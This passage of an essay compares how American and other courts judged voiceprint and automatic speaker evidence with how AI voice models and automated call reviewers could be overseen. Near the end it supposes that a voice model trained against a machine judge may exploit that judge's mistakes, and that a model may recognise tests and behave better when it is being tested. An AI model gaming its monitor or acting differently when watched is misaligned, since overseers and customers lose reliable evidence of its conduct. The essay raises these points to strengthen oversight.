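The appeals court rejected that ruling in *United States v. Addison* (1974). It held that voiceprints lacked general acceptance and warned that scientific proof can take on "a posture of mystic infallibility" for jurors, but it upheld the convictions because the other evidence was strong. Several other federal appeals courts approved voiceprints under *Frye*. Morrison and Thompson cite a count of published rulings from 1967 to 1999, with 22 for admission and 15 for exclusion. Nobody knows how many juries heard voiceprint evidence in trials that produced no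 published ruling.

### Voiceprints in Angleton

The case that did most to end voiceprint testimony was that of Robert Angleton, whom prosecutors accused of having his wife killed. Police had seized a tape from his brother, and the defense wanted to use voiceprint testimony about an unknown voice on it. Stephen Cain, an examiner who had trained under Tosi, compared that voice with a recording of Angleton reading the same words. At least 80% of the comparable words looked or sounded different, so he reported a "possible elimination". Hirotaka Nakasone, an FBI scientist who had also worked with Tosi, testified for the prosecution about the method's flaws.

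The judge, Rosenthal (2003), in *United States v. Angleton*, excluded Cain's testimony. Both judges considered Tosi's study, but they drew very different conclusions about the method:

| Question | *Raymond* (1972) | *Angleton* (2003) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had anyone tested it? | Yes, and Tosi had fixed the main faults in Kersta's experiment | Yes, and the tests had "found [it] wanting" in critical respects |
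| How often was it wrong? | About 2% of the time, leaving out uncertain answers | Unknown, because error rates varied widely with the conditions |
| What controlled its use? | The skill and caution of an expert examiner | A written protocol, but examiners still made subjective choices |
| Did scientists accept it? | Yes, since Tosi's study | No, there was great dispute |

In one of the studies before Rosenthal, the error rate depended heavily on the conditions. In 1973, Barry Hazen found an error rate of about 12% when the known and unknown speakers said a word in the same context, and 52% to 57% when the contexts differed. Cain's procedure was closer to the same-context condition, since Angleton had read out the words on the tape. But reading aloud differs from ordinary conversation, and 12% is still six times the rate that had impressed Gasch.

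The *Daubert* question about error rates probably contributed to the different result. But Rosenthal also had thirty more years of research to draw on, and the federal government opposed the evidence, with the FBI's own specialist as a witness. The *Raymond* opinion names no scientist who testified against voiceprints at the hearing. *Daubert* did not always lead to exclusion. In 1999 Alaska's supreme court applied it and upheld a trial judge's decision to admit voiceprint testimony, also from Cain.

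By late 2016, Morrison and Thompson had found no reported case since *Angleton* in which spectrographic testimony survived a *Daubert* challenge.

### Automatic voice comparison

Software that compares voices raises different questions, because testers can run it on thousands of pairs of recordings. In *United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a terrorism case in New York, prosecutors offered an expert who had used automatic speaker recognition along with listening and acoustic measurements. The judge held a long hearing on whether to admit the testimony, but the case soon ended in a negotiated plea and the judge never ruled. (Morrison had advised one of the defendants.)

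The combination of methods would have made a ruling difficult, because an error rate for the software alone doesn't measure how accurate the expert is after adjusting its answer by ear. In Basu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary listeners who made such adjustments mostly made the software's answers worse. An expert might do better, but only a test of the whole procedure could show it.

When a court excludes a voice expert, jurors may still have to decide who was speaking. In a 2013 case in Puerto Rico, the judge excluded a voice expert partly because jurors were "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices themselves. Morrison and Thompson call this confidence misplaced, and later experiments by Basu and colleagues support them. A court that rejects a mediocre method may therefore leave the decision to a worse one, the jurors' own listening.

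### The 2023 change to Rule 702

Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Rules of Evidence* prints them as amended to December 2024. Under Rule 702, an expert witness must be able to help the jury, have enough facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case.

Since 2023, the rule's text has also required the party offering the expert to show the judge that these conditions are more likely than not met. The standard was not new, but according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, many courts and litigants had been treating the conditions as questions about how much weight the jury should give the testimony.

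Suppose an expert's voice software has passed tests only on studio recordings, but the case concerns a phone call. Before the amendment, a judge might have let the expert testify and left the jury to consider the mismatch. Now the judge should exclude the testimony unless the software probably works on phone calls too. In September 2026 the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which supervises the drafting committee, reported that it had approved a similar amendment to Rule 104 for public comment. That amendment would apply the same standard of proof to admissibility decisions generally.

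### Machine evidence without an expert

Rule 702 leaves a gap when nobody testifies as an expert. A police officer who runs a facial recognition program may know only how to operate it. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no federal rule directly bars an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, published in August 2025, would have applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee reported that this version drew more than 70 written comments, as well as testimony at two hearings.

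The committee's revised draft of May 2026 covers "artificial intelligence" instead. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice. A note attached to the draft lists what judges would usually consider:

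- whether the inputs, including the training data, suit the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access
- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why the system works

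According to the note, judges should usually reject a process that nobody can explain. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the developer trained the system and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. This is close to PCAST's approach to human examiners, and it would also suit a machine judge.

The draft rule might not cover a speech recognizer's transcript of a call, one of the most common machine-made summaries, even though the transcript may contain invented words. The rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and courts often let ordinary witnesses describe what they heard on a recording.

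### Where Rule 707 stands

Proposed Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided against another round of comments on the revised draft and planned to consult technology experts first. In September the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure listed the rule only as under "continued consideration". Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

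The delay may become permanent. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Some commenters thought the rule premature because the problem had not yet arisen. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice objected to the first version as too broad. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objected that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony, which could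 happen if parties treated it as permission to do without an expert. The revised draft's preference for experts reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

Testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026 argued for standards written specifically for machines, instead of ones borrowed from "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The drawback is that the same output would be subject to one set of rules if an expert presented it and another if it were offered without one.

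Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI systems, with exceptions for those that deserve admission. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court. The committee doubts that the existing rule applies, because its remedy is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's proposal would stop an officer from casually quoting a chatbot. Its effect on routine machine output would depend on the exceptions, which courts developed for human statements and don't require an error rate.

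The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), to hold in reserve. A party who claims that a recording is fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. In a note to the draft, the committee warns that testimony from a witness who knows the speaker will not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because the witness may mistake a deepfake for a real recording. Barrington and colleagues' experiment with cloned voices supports this caution. But only 15 respondents to a survey of federal judges had dealt with deepfake issues, so the committee sees no need for the rule yet.

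### Summaries of recordings

A court can't play 1,667 hours of phone calls to a jury. Under Rule 1006, it may admit a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of recordings too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party offering the summary must make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order that party to bring them to court. The University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)* gives the current text.

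An amendment to *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*, in force since December 2024, states that a summary of recordings can itself be evidence, whether or not the recordings are admitted. It also separates such summaries from illustrative aids, which only help people follow other evidence. The Australian courts in *Butera* treated transcripts as aids of this kind.

If the bank were sued over its sales calls, a count of the times the agent stated the price would fit Rule 1006 fairly well, because anyone with the recordings could repeat the count. A chart of how "friendly" the agent sounded would be harder to defend, because it depends on a machine judge's interpretation. A court would probably want to know whether that interpretation was reliable before accepting the chart as a summary.

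The rule protects the other side only if somebody examines the originals. A customer suing over one policy is unlikely to listen to 10,000 calls, and a second program might share the first one's mistakes. But with access to the recordings, the customer's lawyer can choose which calls to check. If the bank kept the summaries and deleted the recordings, nobody could check the summaries against the calls.

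### Reforms in Britain and Canada

England and Wales regulate forensic laboratories before their evidence reaches a judge. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave a regulator legal powers, and the regulator's code of practice took effect in October 2023. Laboratories that do work covered by the code have to validate their methods. The regulator can order a laboratory to stop work that puts an investigation or a trial at serious risk. Breaking the code doesn't automatically make evidence inadmissible, but a court can take the breach into account.

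A regulator can require validation even when nobody in a particular case has the money or knowledge to ask for it, whereas *Daubert* usually protects a defendant only if a lawyer objects.

Other reforms address disclosure of AI use and AI-generated evidence. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports an instruction that follows a recommendation from the UK's Civil Justice Council. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules that also cover deepfakes. The province's rules committee expected to release the text in November 2026.

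### Did the rules work?

Voiceprint testimony disappeared from most American courts, but the rules were only part of the reason. Bruce Koenig, the former FBI agent, testified in a 1995 case that the number of practitioners had fallen to about a dozen. *Daubert* was then only two years old, so it can't explain most of that decline. The FBI's refusal to testify about voiceprints and the critical 1979 report probably contributed more. Rosenthal wrote the most thorough rejection of the method 36 years after a court first approved it.

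A ruling in Texas evidently had little effect on laboratories outside the United States, where police kept using spectrograms. For *INTERPOL survey of the use of speaker identification by law enforcement agencies*, Geoffrey Morrison and colleagues (2016) sent questionnaires to INTERPOL's 190 member countries and received 91 responses, 44 of them from agencies with access to speaker identification. Spectrographic methods, with or without listening, were the most popular in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, and South and Central America. European agencies most often combined listening with acoustic measurements. The survey doesn't show how many convictions depended on any of these methods.

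It is harder to establish how courts have treated experts who only listen. Harry Hollien, a speech scientist, wrote in 2016 that listening-only methods had satisfied *Daubert* in well over 150 cases. Morrison and Thompson asked for references but received none. They found two published rulings that excluded listening-only testimony under *Daubert* and none that admitted it.

### Judges and cross-examination

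Critics of *Daubert* doubt that judges can evaluate scientific methods. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected at the time that the Supreme Court's ruling might turn judges into "amateur scientists". In a 2001 survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, only about 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Judges may have learned more since then, but the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 suggests many were still misapplying a much simpler legal requirement.

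The main alternative is to admit more evidence and let the other side challenge it. The *Daubert* court said that evidence that is shaky but good enough to admit should be challenged through cross-examination and opposing evidence. This approach respects the jury's role and avoids excluding weak but useful methods. Gasch took a similar view in *Raymond*, letting jurors decide how much credence to give the voiceprint.

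But cross-examination can't reveal how often a method is wrong if nobody has measured it, and in *Raymond* nobody had measured this for professionals like Nash. It also can't undo priming once jurors have read a false transcript and heard its words in the recording. It is better for judges to require test results before admitting the evidence, and for lawyers to use those results to argue about its weight.

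Rerunning a machine judge on an altered recording is more informative than questioning it about its verdict. The revised Rule 707 note suggests that the opposing party could partly replace cross-examination by presenting data, expert criticism or inconsistent outputs from the same system.

### Where the comparison with AI oversight breaks down

AI overseers have some advantages over courts. The bank can have its machine judge repeat a comparison with no memory of the first one and can give it 10,000 test cases, neither of which was possible with Nash. The bank can also make test calls with known answers, whereas a court usually has to rely on experiments that somebody else ran for another purpose.

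The largest disadvantage is that oversight often has no opposing party. In *Angleton*, the government had a reason to attack the voiceprint and a specialist who could do it. At the bank, the manager, the company that sells the machine judge and the developer of the voice model would all prefer a report that nothing is wrong. The customers might object, but they never see the scores. Even in court, the opposing side may lack the means to challenge an expert. In one drug case, the defense lawyer never obtained a voice expert, and a federal appeals court excused this because the law on such evidence was so uncertain.

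The bank could create an opponent by paying outside testers for each missed case of pressure they find. The testers would need access to the recordings without the bank choosing which ones they heard.

Rejecting evidence also has different effects in court and in oversight. Excluding a voiceprint weakens the prosecution's case and so helps the defendant, but if the bank rejects its machine judge as unvalidated and does nothing else, the voice model keeps making calls with less supervision. Strict exclusion therefore makes sense for claims that the model is safe, but not for alarms. An unvalidated alarm can still be a reason to play a recording, much as the FBI used spectrograms for leads but not as testimony.

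A recording in a criminal case is also fixed, so the caller can't change it to suit the examiner's method. A voice model's developer can replace the model at any time, as OpenAI did when it followed GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Live-1.1 after about four months. Error rates measured on calls from the old model may not apply to the new one. If the developer trains the model to score well with a machine judge, the model may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

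A voice model may also recognize a test, as some of Houston's firearms examiners did when they identified mock cases. It might notice a tester's unnatural questions and behave better than it would with a customer. The bank can avoid this problem when testing the judge by planting finished recordings in the review queue, but not when testing the voice model, which has to take part in the conversation.

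### Rules that a developer or regulator could adopt

Several court rules could work in AI oversight with some changes:

| Court rule | Version for AI oversight | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The party offering expert evidence shows that the method is reliable (Rule 702) | The vendor reports error rates on calls like the bank's before the bank relies on the judge | Somebody has to repeat the tests after each update |
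| The other side gets access to the originals (Rule 1006) | The bank keeps the recordings and lets outside reviewers choose which to hear | Customers' privacy, and the time it takes to listen |
| The other side gets notice (draft Rule 707) | The bank tells a customer who disputes a sale that software reviewed the call | The customer may not know how to challenge the software |
| Judges look for records and independent evaluation (draft Rule 707's note) | The bank stores the judge's version, settings and inputs, and researchers can test it | The vendor may withdraw the old version |

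The standard of proof would need to change as well. "More likely than not" may be enough to admit one piece of evidence that a jury will weigh against others. But if a regulator approved ten monitoring systems, each with a 60% chance of being reliable, it should expect about four to be unreliable. A limit on the plausible miss rate would be a better requirement for systems that could do serious harm.

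No AI developer or regulator appears to have adopted all of these rules. OpenAI published detection and false-alarm rates for GPT-4o's voice classifier and let outside testers use the model, but it chose the test clips itself. The European Union's AI Act comes closer in some respects, requiring providers of "high-risk" systems to build in automatic logging and state the systems' accuracy in their instructions. The EU has moved to postpone these duties. A voice model that sells insurance over the phone would not clearly count as high-risk, and the Act gives customers no general right to have an independent expert test the software that reviewed their call.
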